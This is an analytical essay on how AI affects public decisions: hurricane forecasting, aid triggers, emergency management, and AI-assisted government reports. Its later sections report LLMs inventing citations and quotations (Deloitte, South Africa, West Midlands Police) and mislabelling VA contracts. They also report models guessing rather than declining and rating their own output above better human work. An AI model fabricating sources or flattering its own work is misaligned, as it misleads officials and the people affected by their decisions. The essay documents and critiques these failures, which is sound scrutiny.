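The NHC first used AI weather models in live forecasting in 2025, and the most accurate came from Google DeepMind. Conventional models use supercomputers to solve equations that describe the atmosphere. AI models start from the same current conditions but apply patterns learned from decades of past weather, which is much faster.

The table gives the average distance in nautical miles (one is about 1.85 kilometres) between the predicted and actual positions of the storm's centre in 2025.

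| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's average track error in the Atlantic was 18% smaller than the official forecast's at three days, though Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage there slight. In the eastern Pacific, its error was 27% smaller at four days. On intensity, or wind strength, the forecasters were about level with the model in the Atlantic and ahead of it at every lead time in the eastern Pacific.

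In 2025, DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks with less error than the official forecast at most lead times in both oceans. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, which may be true of older models over several seasons.

These scores compare DeepMind's model alone with forecasters who could use its output and many other tools when they wrote the official forecast, so they are not a comparison between people and AI. When the forecasters chose a different track from DeepMind's, they made the forecast worse on average. This does not mean they were careless, because they could not have known at the start of the season that a new model would outperform the rest. The sample is also small. The three-day Atlantic figures cover 103 forecasts from about a dozen storms,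 and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to share errors.

The model did well again in 2026. Through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its intensity forecasts were about as accurate. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) attributes these figures to former NHC branch chief James Franklin. They provide little evidence of the model's accuracy on Atlantic hurricanes, because the Atlantic had only one all season, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The NHC published its 2025 scores in March 2026, so official figures for the whole of 2026 will probably come out in spring 2027.

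### Following the model

The one Atlantic hurricane, Isaias, shows how far forecasters had come to rely on AI. Three days before landfall, the main conventional models predicted it would come ashore near Louisiana or Mississippi, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026). DeepMind's model pointed to Florida from the start. Forecasters followed the DeepMind model closely and predicted a Category 2 hurricane in their first advisory, before the storm had a name, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*. Isaias struck the Florida Panhandle on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane.

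Forecasters had taken a similar risk in October 2025. Relying largely on DeepMind's model, they predicted that Hurricane Melissa, then a Category 1 storm, would reach Category 5, the top of the scale. They had never made such a prediction so early in a storm's development. The forecast gave Jamaica almost three days' notice that the storm would intensify rapidly.

In both cases, the forecasters helped people prepare by agreeing with the system. A high adherence rate would have been a good sign, because they had tested the model, worked with Google on its training data and followed its results for months. But they did not accept all of the model's forecasts. According to Infobae, NHC director Michael Brennan said the official intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, and that the model had done poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the Pacific.

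Forecasters cannot easily tell in advance which of the model's predictions will fail. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), meteorologist Michael Lowry calls the model a "black box" because nobody knows why it gets a forecast right or wrong. Forecasters can, however, compare its predictions with those of other models and with the storm. NHC operations chief Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that an algorithm does not examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. A specialist who sees from those data that the model started with an inaccurate picture of the storm has a good reason to depart from its forecast.

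When a model has a regular bias, software may soon replace the specialist who corrects for it. In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storm tracks well but badly underestimated intensity. A forecaster who knew this could use the track and ignore the wind speed. But the centre has since added a software correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season. The NHC also has a program, HCCA, that combines models and adjusts for their past biases, and it was the best guide to intensity in Franklin's 2026 figures. Forecasters seem more likely to improve on the software when a storm is unusual, but a season's average does not show how often they do.

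The NHC added DeepMind's model to some of its automatic blends in 2026. If the forecaster and the blend follow the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence that the forecast is right. Hogsett points out that AI and conventional models make different kinds of errors, which is a reason to keep running the conventional ones even in years when they score worse.

### The value of a steady forecast

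Part of the official forecast's extra error comes from a deliberate choice to change it gradually. Models can change their predictions sharply from one run to the next, while forecasters prefer to make small adjustments until they are sure a shift is real. A county that starts an evacuation after one forecast and cancels it after the next spends money on both and may confuse residents. Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official four- and five-day forecasts were steadier than those of the leading conventional models and blends they examined. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model.

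Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii's western islands in September 2026, shows why average accuracy can mislead. DeepMind's model had substantially smaller track errors overall, but its predictions jumped around while the official track moved steadily east. Local 10 reported that Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local officials could have found the official forecast more useful despite its larger average error.

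Gradual adjustment can also make a forecast lag behind events. A forecaster who only partly adjusts to new evidence is anchored to her earlier forecast, much as reviewers of consultation responses can be anchored to a tool's labels. Before AI models arrived, the NHC tended to raise its intensity forecasts in steps as a storm grew, so they often lagged behind the storm, according to KSL. Its forecast of Isaias's strength was much bolder. People are also not always steadier than AI. Brennan said forecasters followed the AI models on Isaias partly because those models had been more consistent than the conventional ones.

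To judge how much accuracy is worth giving up for a steadier forecast, researchers would have to study what local officials did after each update as well as the track errors. They would need to know whether a jump in the forecast led officials to act too early, too late or twice.

### Aid that a forecast releases

Humanitarian agencies sometimes deliberately limit discretion by agreeing in advance on a forecast threshold, or trigger, the work to pay for and the source of the money. When a forecast reaches the trigger at the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), an automated process starts releasing funds to projects already approved. By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 such arrangements in 20 countries (CERF, 2025).

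The main argument for triggers is that officials can act faster when the river starts to rise because they have already debated costs and thresholds. They can hold that debate months before a flood, when nobody is pressing them for money and they have time to examine the forecasts. An agreed rule also makes it harder for officials to favour a politically important district or to delay until television pictures make the need obvious.

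OCHA's *Anticipatory Action* (2025) reports that early action in southern Africa's 2023–24 drought had a net benefit of 30% over a traditional response and reached people six to ten months sooner. OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, helps set up these schemes, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

A 30% gain would offset only a few false activations. Suppose that a dollar of ordinary relief brings a dollar of benefit, a dollar of early relief brings $1.30, and money released for a disaster that never comes is wasted. Across ten equal payments, the gains would outweigh the waste if two activations were false, but not if three were. The hospital could tolerate nine false alarms in ten because evacuating prevented a loss ten times its cost. Some early spending, such as repairing wells, would still be useful without a disaster, and ordinary relief may be worth more than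 it costs. The scheme could then tolerate more false activations, but agencies still need to know roughly how many to expect.

In Nigeria's 2025 flood scheme, people set the forecast thresholds and chose the projects in advance, and national experts could catch a faulty forecast before the money was released. The scheme covered floods on the Benue River in Adamawa State and used forecasts from the Global Flood Awareness System and from Google's Flood Hub, an AI forecasting service. Anticipation Hub (2025), a website about early humanitarian action, reports that the forecasts reached the thresholds on 7 September and that the government's weather and water agencies confirmed them. This released $7 million.

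That November, officials, aid groups and local responders spent three days discussing what had worked and where the process had failed, according to OCHA's *Nigeria*. Such a review should separate two easily confused questions: whether a flood followed, and whether the forecast justified acting when the agencies did.

A correct forecast does not help people if the payments are not ready. In 2022 the charity GiveDirectly ran a trial of flood payments in Kogi, another Nigerian state, but it had enrolled too few people beforehand and had designed the scheme to pay only after major flooding had hit. This is close to a missed activation, although the fault lay in the scheme's design and not in a flood forecast. For 2024 the charity enrolled 38,000 people in advance and paid 3,250 of them before the severe floods. Staff also compared the forecasts each day with residents' reports of water levels,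 and used residents' knowledge of past floods to improve the triggers. This gave local people a say in the triggers before they took effect and a way to notice when the forecast did not match the river's actual level.

Discretion and triggers can also work together. When a cyclone approached Mozambique, the country's trigger scheme was not yet finished. Two days before landfall, the UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator approved $4 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), on condition that the wind was still dangerously strong when the storm reached the coast. The storm met that condition, and CERF released the money faster than it had released any earlier emergency grant of its kind, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The condition let the coordinator exercise judgement early without committing the fund to pay if the storm weakened. However, the money came at landfall,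 too late to pay for preparations.

### What emergency managers want from AI

Most local emergency managers have neither the NHC's specialists nor its years of scores. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 American organisations. Participants suggested 40 uses for AI, and most often wanted help understanding what was happening in a disaster, such as predictions of its effects and summaries of incoming reports. One rural manager described constantly filtering out "white noise" to find what mattered. Others wanted a system that could compare the latest situation with their emergency plans and identify when to act, so that they would not have to search a 120-page plan during a flood.

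Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 American emergency managers for *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management* and collected 136 possible uses of AI. They found that commercial products were extremely expensive and usually served only narrow purposes.

The managers in the workshops worried about errors that nobody would catch. Some staff already use LLMs through personal accounts, and managers feared that less experienced colleagues would base recommendations on flawed output. One office has an experienced planner check an LLM's assessments of emergency plans. A city is building dispatch software that will send notifications automatically after a person approves them.

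Many places have no second person to do the checking. More than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff, according to research that Greenberg and Anderson cite. One participant, the only emergency manager in his jurisdiction, uses LLMs at night to research the plans he works on during the day. He has to use his spare time to review work he requested himself. A state office could check a sample of such plans for several counties, which might protect residents better than requiring managers to review their own.

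These studies help identify the problems managers have, but they are weaker evidence of what AI would do for them. The workshops were part of an initiative to promote AI in emergency management, and people who agree to attend may be unusually interested in it. Participants may also behave differently with a warning on the screen than their statements about trust suggest, as experiments with other officials have found.

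### The missing evidence on evacuations

None of this evidence shows whether AI recommendations help officials make better evacuation decisions. The hurricane scores concern storm tracks, and the workshops recorded opinions. In the Portuguese naval exercise on disaster relief, the officers never received a deliberately bad plan. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that agencies have used AI to plan evacuation routes. But a system that finds the fastest route can still give bad advice on whether or when people should leave.

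More time for review might help people catch more of an AI's errors, though not all of them. Domfeh and Dancy (2025), in *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, describe an experiment in which people rejected 48% of an AI's wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. This was a general test of how people use AI predictions, so it is weak evidence of how an official would perform with six hours to decide, while taking phone calls and under pressure from a mayor for an answer.

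Agencies could test evacuation advice without putting anyone in danger. They could disguise past storms by changing the names and maps, show officials the forecasts in their original order, and give a randomly chosen half of the officials an AI's recommendation. Some recommendations would contain planted errors, such as treating a closed bridge as open. Researchers would have to judge each decision by the probabilities and likely consequences known at the time, because judging it only by where the storm went would count every justified false alarm as a mistake.

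## Errors in policy evaluations and case summaries written with AI

Reviewers can't measure the errors in a policy report on a single scale, as hurricane forecasters can in nautical miles once a storm has passed. A report may contain hundreds of claims that need different kinds of checks, and the reviewer often has only the finished text.

An LLM can invent a source that looks real, with a plausible title, a real author's name, a journal and page numbers. Looking up the source takes a few minutes and usually shows whether it exists. Checking whether a real source supports the claim takes longer, because someone has to read it.

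Omissions are even harder to detect. A caseworker has to read the whole transcript of a 50-page interview to find out whether a two-page summary left out a second arrest. A reviewer who doubts a risk score can form her own opinion from the file, but a reviewer checking a summary gets her opinion of the case from that same summary.

Random checks can catch invented sources. If 10 of a report's 200 references are invented, a reviewer who looks up 20 at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one. Finding one is reason enough to check the rest. Random checks don't work for omissions, because there is no list of missing facts to sample from.

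### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises people on benefits who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte had to check whether the framework's software followed the law and the department's policy. Its final report is dated 4 July 2025.

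Seven weeks later, a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed. According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. One of them was cited on five pages. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams did not seem to exist either. A fourth source, an article by Terry Carney about conditions on welfare, was real but had a different title, and Deloitte had used it to support a point about modular software design. Paoli (2025) wrote in Fortune that the report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

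Deloitte explained the errors in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had approved one use of AI, an LLM that helped analyse the software's code, after Deloitte set out the risks and how it would manage them. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's team also used LLMs for two small editing jobs, shortening the summary of a court case and completing and formatting the citations. The known errors came from this editing, which the department did not know about.

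A check before the final edit cannot catch errors that the edit introduces. The team had given the LLM its complete list of sources, so comparing the citations in the final text with that list should have revealed any work that was not on it.

Deloitte said that its staff had been trained to check AI output against the sources, and that their review had corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in an apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that despite this training, staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. Deloitte did not report how many errors the first review corrected, so nobody can calculate what share it caught.

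Deloitte maintained that the corrections changed none of its findings. That may be true of the findings about the code, which did not depend on legal scholarship. But if the argument did not rely on Crawford's book, citing it on five pages misled readers about how well the argument was supported.

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587. HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that the firm returned about that much of its A$440,000 fee. According to Accounting Times, the finance department looked into whether Deloitte had breached the code for government suppliers and asked other agencies about the quality of Deloitte's work.

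Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had never mentioned AI as the cause, and asked it to correct the record. A department that does not know an LLM has edited the references has less reason to check them.

Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a full review, and the department published a corrected report in October. It replaced that version in February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The full review had apparently missed something, even though the reviewers knew what to look for.

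A Deloitte report on the health workforce, written for a Canadian provincial government, also cited nonexistent studies and attributed them to real researchers. Fortune's *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research* (2025) reports that the firm corrected the text and again stood by its findings.

### South Africa's draft AI policy

South African officials also missed invented sources in a draft national AI policy, which the communications department published for public comment on 10 April 2026. News24 then discovered that several of the academic journals cited in the draft were fictitious. The minister, Solly Malatsi, announced within weeks that he was withdrawing the draft, and formally withdrew it in June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

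Malatsi had reviewed the policy. In Daily Maverick's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026), he says his side gave the department robust feedback from the first draft onwards but did not check the bibliography. He had assumed that officials would not rely on AI without declaring it.

Senior staff have long read the argument and assumed that whoever cited a work had at least seen it. That assumption fails when an LLM supplies the references, and each reviewer can then believe that someone else has checked them.

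The lesson Malatsi drew was to check every detail, down to the commas. A minister cannot do that for every document they sign, and it seems more practical to make one named official responsible for opening each source. An expert panel is helping to rewrite the policy, and Malatsi hopes to take a new draft to Cabinet by March 2027, almost a year after the first one appeared.

### Contract cancellations at Veterans Affairs

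In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000. An AI tool for the VA's review was written by Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia had no experience in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code.

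The tool used an LLM to extract the basic facts about each contract and decide whether the VA could do without it. It labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning dispensable.

It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have seen the figure repeated. An official checking one contract at a time could easily miss the repetition, but could have found the correct amount in a public database.

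Whether a hospital needs a service is harder to check. The LLM received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and Lavingia's instructions did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits". In one case in ProPublica's analysis of the instructions, the LLM found none of the details it was meant to find, but still labelled the contract munchable on the grounds that there was no evidence it involved patient care. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients. An official who read only the LLM's reasoning would not have learned that the contract involved lifts.

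Lavingia said the VA did not cancel any contract without human review, and that its staff corrected the values that were wrong. A VA spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. ProPublica found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments.

These few cancellations do not show whether the review worked. The VA may have had other reasons for them, and it did not publish details of the nearly 600 contracts officials said it had ended, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the tool's recommendations staff rejected.

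Before Lavingia arrived, employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to his list, reviewers had little chance of explaining why a hospital needed a contract. ProPublica found that the revisions made to the tool's instructions in response to past errors dealt only with cases where it had flagged too few contracts.

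Many employees said they could not see who made the final decisions, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them. ProPublica reported that two senators asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. DOGE dismissed Lavingia just after he gave a magazine an interview about his work, and there is no sign that the tool's errors were the reason.

### A football match that never took place

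In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police assessed the risks of a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. The force advised the city's Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations about safety at public events, that visiting fans should not attend. On 16 October, the group agreed.

It met again on 24 October to reconsider the evidence, and the police gave it a written report. According to that report, Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United in November 2023. The two clubs had played no such match. The false claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

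Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the operation's silver commander, the officer in charge of planning, wrote the report with approval from the most senior level of the force. That approval did not replace the check missing lower down, where some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and the officer responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report.

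Journalists and MPs exposed the errors. The Sunday Times asked the Dutch police about the report's claims about violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and the police did not recognise some of the claims. MPs then asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He first blamed "social media scraping", and a month later said that the force did not use AI and that the reference to the match came from a Google search. Another interviewee told Cooke's inspectors about Copilot, and Guildford corrected his evidence.

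The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that Guildford did not intentionally mislead MPs, because nobody had told him that Copilot had been used, but criticises his lack of curiosity. He could have found this out in minutes if the police report had listed a source for every claim.

The false match cannot explain the original decision, which came eight days earlier. However, the committee found that a police letter of 10 October already contained claims about Amsterdam that came partly from an AI search. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog, says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban (IOPC (2026)). This fits the dates only if the IOPC means the group's later decision to keep the ban.

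AI was only part of the problem. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report. The report said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but the Dutch police knew only of a Maccabi supporter who had been thrown into a canal. It also gave a figure of 5,000 Dutch officers, which Guildford later called a "professional assumption". Cooke blamed confirmation bias, which can also encourage people to follow AI results selectively. Banning Copilot would have kept the West Ham match out of the report, but it would not have removed that bias.

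On 14 January 2026 the Home Secretary told Parliament that she had lost confidence in Guildford, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), and he retired that week. In August the watchdog announced an investigation into him, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer. The head of the force lost his position before anyone disciplined the person who ran the search, so this is not a typical "moral crumple zone".

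### Summaries of asylum interviews

Cases like these become public only when somebody notices an error. They show that errors can pass several layers of review, but not how often. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five government cases, but nobody knows how many documents governments have written with AI. News reports probably also overrepresent invented references, because an outside reader can discover in minutes that a reference doesn't exist, while an omission may never be noticed.

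The UK Home Office's test of a tool that summarises asylum interviews is more informative about error rates, because specialists checked every summary before anyone used it. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trials in 2024. In the first, 60 decision-makers used summaries and 15 worked as usual. In the second, 45 used summaries and 15 worked as usual. Interview transcripts could be 50 pages or longer.

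The specialists rejected 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. Decision-makers who received the remaining summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

The evaluation leaves out the specialists' time. Because 9% of summaries were rejected, saving 23 minutes on each of the others averages about 21 minutes for every summary the tool produced. If a specialist needed longer than that to check a summary against a long transcript, the Home Office as a whole lost time. Dropping the check would save the specialists' time, but about one summary in eleven would then reach decision-makers with a fault that specialists would have caught.

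Sampled decisions were of similar quality with and without the summaries. This is mildly reassuring, but the decision-makers saw only summaries that had passed the check, so the result does not show how they would handle faulty ones. The Home Office does not give the sample size or report assigning staff at random. It chose the two offices because they were available and relied on staff to log their own times.

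In a survey after the first trial, 77% of respondents said that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. The Home Office also reports that 23% of users, probably six of the 26 who answered, were not fully confident in the summaries. Users' confidence does not show whether the summaries were accurate. None of the decision-makers interviewed later thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice such an influence.

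The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, and some interviewees said this reduced the time they saved. The designers had left references out to keep the trial simple. References would help a decision-maker check the points in a summary, but not find anything it had left out. In a separate trial, a tool that searched and summarised official guidance on applicants' home countries saved an average of 37 minutes per case, although staff still had to open the full guidance document.

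Alex Norris, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in April 2026 that decision-makers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). But a summary can still affect a decision if the official relies on it to decide which parts of the transcript matter. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law site, applicants could challenge decisions because both asylum tools create new text for the decision-maker instead of just organising the existing sources.

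An applicant can hardly challenge an error in an AI-written summary if she does not know that an official used one. Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) calls for the Home Office to list the AI tools in the public register, for an independent investigation, and for remedies for affected applicants. Giving applicants a copy of the summary would also help, because the person interviewed is most likely to notice what is missing.

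### Error rates of current models

Most of these errors came from models that are now old. Deloitte's in-house tool used GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the models available to Lavingia were already outdated in early 2025. Current models are far more capable, but some still often guess when they do not know a fact.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this by taking the questions a model didn't answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The figures below come from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

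| Model | Share of those questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that answered 80 of 100 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 59% of the rest would make about 12 errors and leave 8 blanks. A model that answered only 60 correctly but gave wrong answers to 4% of the rest would make about 2 errors and leave 38 blanks. The second model might be better for a bibliography, despite giving fewer correct answers, because a reviewer can see a blank and fill it in. The test does not measure how often a model leaves something important out of a summary.

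The tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) are closer to writing a policy evaluation. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings, which is a serious weakness in a tool that summarises evidence for a minister.

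AI models have rated their own output above better work by people. A department that asks a model to review a report the same model wrote may therefore get a favourable assessment of a weak draft.

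## Official inquiries into failed automated decisions

Outsiders exposed many of the errors in AI-written reports by checking references. Errors in thousands of automated government payments are harder for them to detect, because each recipient sees only their own letter. Much of what the public knows about such failures comes from official inquiries, which can obtain an agency's emails, legal advice and complaint files. The most recent major inquiry concerns the algorithm that sets home-care funding in Australia.

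### A result that assessors cannot change

Since 1 November 2025, Australian assessors have had no power to override the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm uses the answers they enter to set a person's funding level, and another uses them to set the person's priority in the queue. Assessors still help prepare the support plan and can approve some services, but only within the limits of the computer's result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that adjacent funding levels differ by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

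One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, that their mother would have to wait ten to eleven months. She had a progressive neurological disease and already needed a lot of help. Someone with such a disease may need much more care by the time the money arrives than at the interview.

The health department argues that the fixed result is fair because aged-care funding is limited and standard rules share it out consistently. This argument is serious because an assessor who has just met a frail person at home has good reason to raise a borderline level and little reason to lower one. If assessors raised one in ten of 200,000 results by a single level, it would cost between A$106 million and A$400 million a year, or other people would have to wait longer.

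Fixed rules guarantee consistency only after someone has entered the answers. Two assessors can record different answers about the same person, and the algorithm may then give that person two different levels. An assessor who dislikes a result might also change an answer, as staff in Polish job centres could, without leaving any record of an override.

The budget argument also has weaknesses. An MP told Parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed providers' limited capacity. A shortage of care workers is still a reason to ration care, but it is not evidence that the algorithm rations it correctly.

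In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the Inspector-General of Aged Care accepts that the tool's purpose is consistency, but also counts it among the programme features that ration access and limit spending. If she is right, some of the results that assessors consider too low may be what the rules were meant to produce. The dispute is then partly about how much care the government should pay for, which a more accurate algorithm would not settle.

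### How much testing the algorithm had

The department says it ran 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 informed changes to the funding algorithm. But Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing heard evidence that the algorithm was never trialled before its rollout. Both accounts could be true, because a trial of the questions can show whether assessors can use them without testing whether the final rules turn the answers into the right level of funding.

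The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian story, adds that the government's public statements had given the impression that the trials and consultations concerned the current model.

Hindustan Times says a proper test would require researchers to assess many people, record what care they needed, and then check whether the services they received led to good results. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need.

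The tool also combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, at least one would be wrong for about 43% of people (1 − 0.95^11). Many of those errors would be too small to change anyone's funding level, and some would cancel out, so the final level could be wrong much less often than that. This kind of calculation cannot show how much less often.

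The department instead blames wrong results on the assessors who enter the answers, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent MP, replied that the department had "missed the point". The department could test its explanation by sending a second assessor to interview a sample of the same people. If careful answers still led to levels that clinicians rejected, the fault would lie in the rules. Even if the department is right, an assessor who sees an implausible result is well placed to notice a wrong answer.

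### The Ombudsman's findings

Anderson published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Under current law, assessors cannot replace a result, even one they consider clinically inappropriate.

The department seems to have been unsure what the law required. Its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) includes an email, marked as high importance, in which one official sent another a list of agreed "Dot points on override" less than three weeks before the new rules began. Anderson concluded that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and might still not understand them.

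He also called the tool a "technological black box", because the public could not find out how an assessor's answers led to a result. When a system is rules-based, the agency chooses whether to keep this hidden. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results. If they could, they could check whether the software follows its rules, but not whether those rules give people the care they need.

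Another finding complicates the argument for an override. The department pays outside organisations to carry out assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion in total, according to the ANAO. Anderson found that the department had not enforced the quality checks in these contracts or verified that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Unqualified assessors may enter wrong answers, as the department suggests, but they may also override correct results. An override would be safer if the department first verified the assessors' qualifications.

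Anderson's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) had pointed out in April that he was examining complaints, not the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), from a charity for people with motor neurone disease, made the same objection. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, Anderson said that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. He may be right, but the percentage cannot be known without a clinical test.

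His strongest conclusions concern how the department ran the system. He argued that a reasonable person would lack confidence that it was "in fact fair and consistent". An agency can deserve that criticism even if most of its decisions are right, because people cannot check a decision without knowing the rules behind it.

Anderson made ten recommendations. The most important is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. He also asked for better explanations of how to seek a review, stronger audits, and a full review of the legislation and the algorithm's rules. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

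Anderson cannot force the department to do more. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short report about one man's complaint, explains that the law lets Anderson make recommendations and ask an agency how it will respond. The report's subtitle urges agencies to be willing to check automated decisions. He published it two months before the home-care override disappeared.

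### Appeals as a form of review

For most older people, an appeal has been the only way to get someone to reconsider the result. About 800 had asked for a review by April 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Reviewer confirmed the decision | 92 |
| Reviewer changed the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
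| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59%. This does not mean that the algorithm is wrong 59% of the time, because people who think their result is wrong are much more likely to appeal. The same reviews could come from a fairly accurate system or a very inaccurate one. Suppose there were 100,000 results in total:

| | 1% of results are wrong | 20% of results are wrong |
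|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong results that a reviewer changes | 132 | 132 |
| Right results that a reviewer confirms | 92 | 92 |
| Share of rulings that change the result | 59% | 59% |
| Share of all errors that appeals correct | 13% | 0.7% |

Choosing between these columns requires knowing how many people with a wrong result never appealed, which the appeal figures do not include. The 215 withdrawn requests add more uncertainty. The share of wrong decisions among the requests with legal standing would be 30% if all 215 had concerned correct decisions and 79% if all had concerned wrong ones.

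The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. The Inspector-General argues that relying on complaints puts an undue burden on older people, particularly those who lack the support or capacity to deal with a formal process. Someone with dementia and no family nearby may need care the most and be the least likely to appeal. Appealing also prolongs the wait. The ANAO reported that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that those outside hospital waited an average of 53.5 days.

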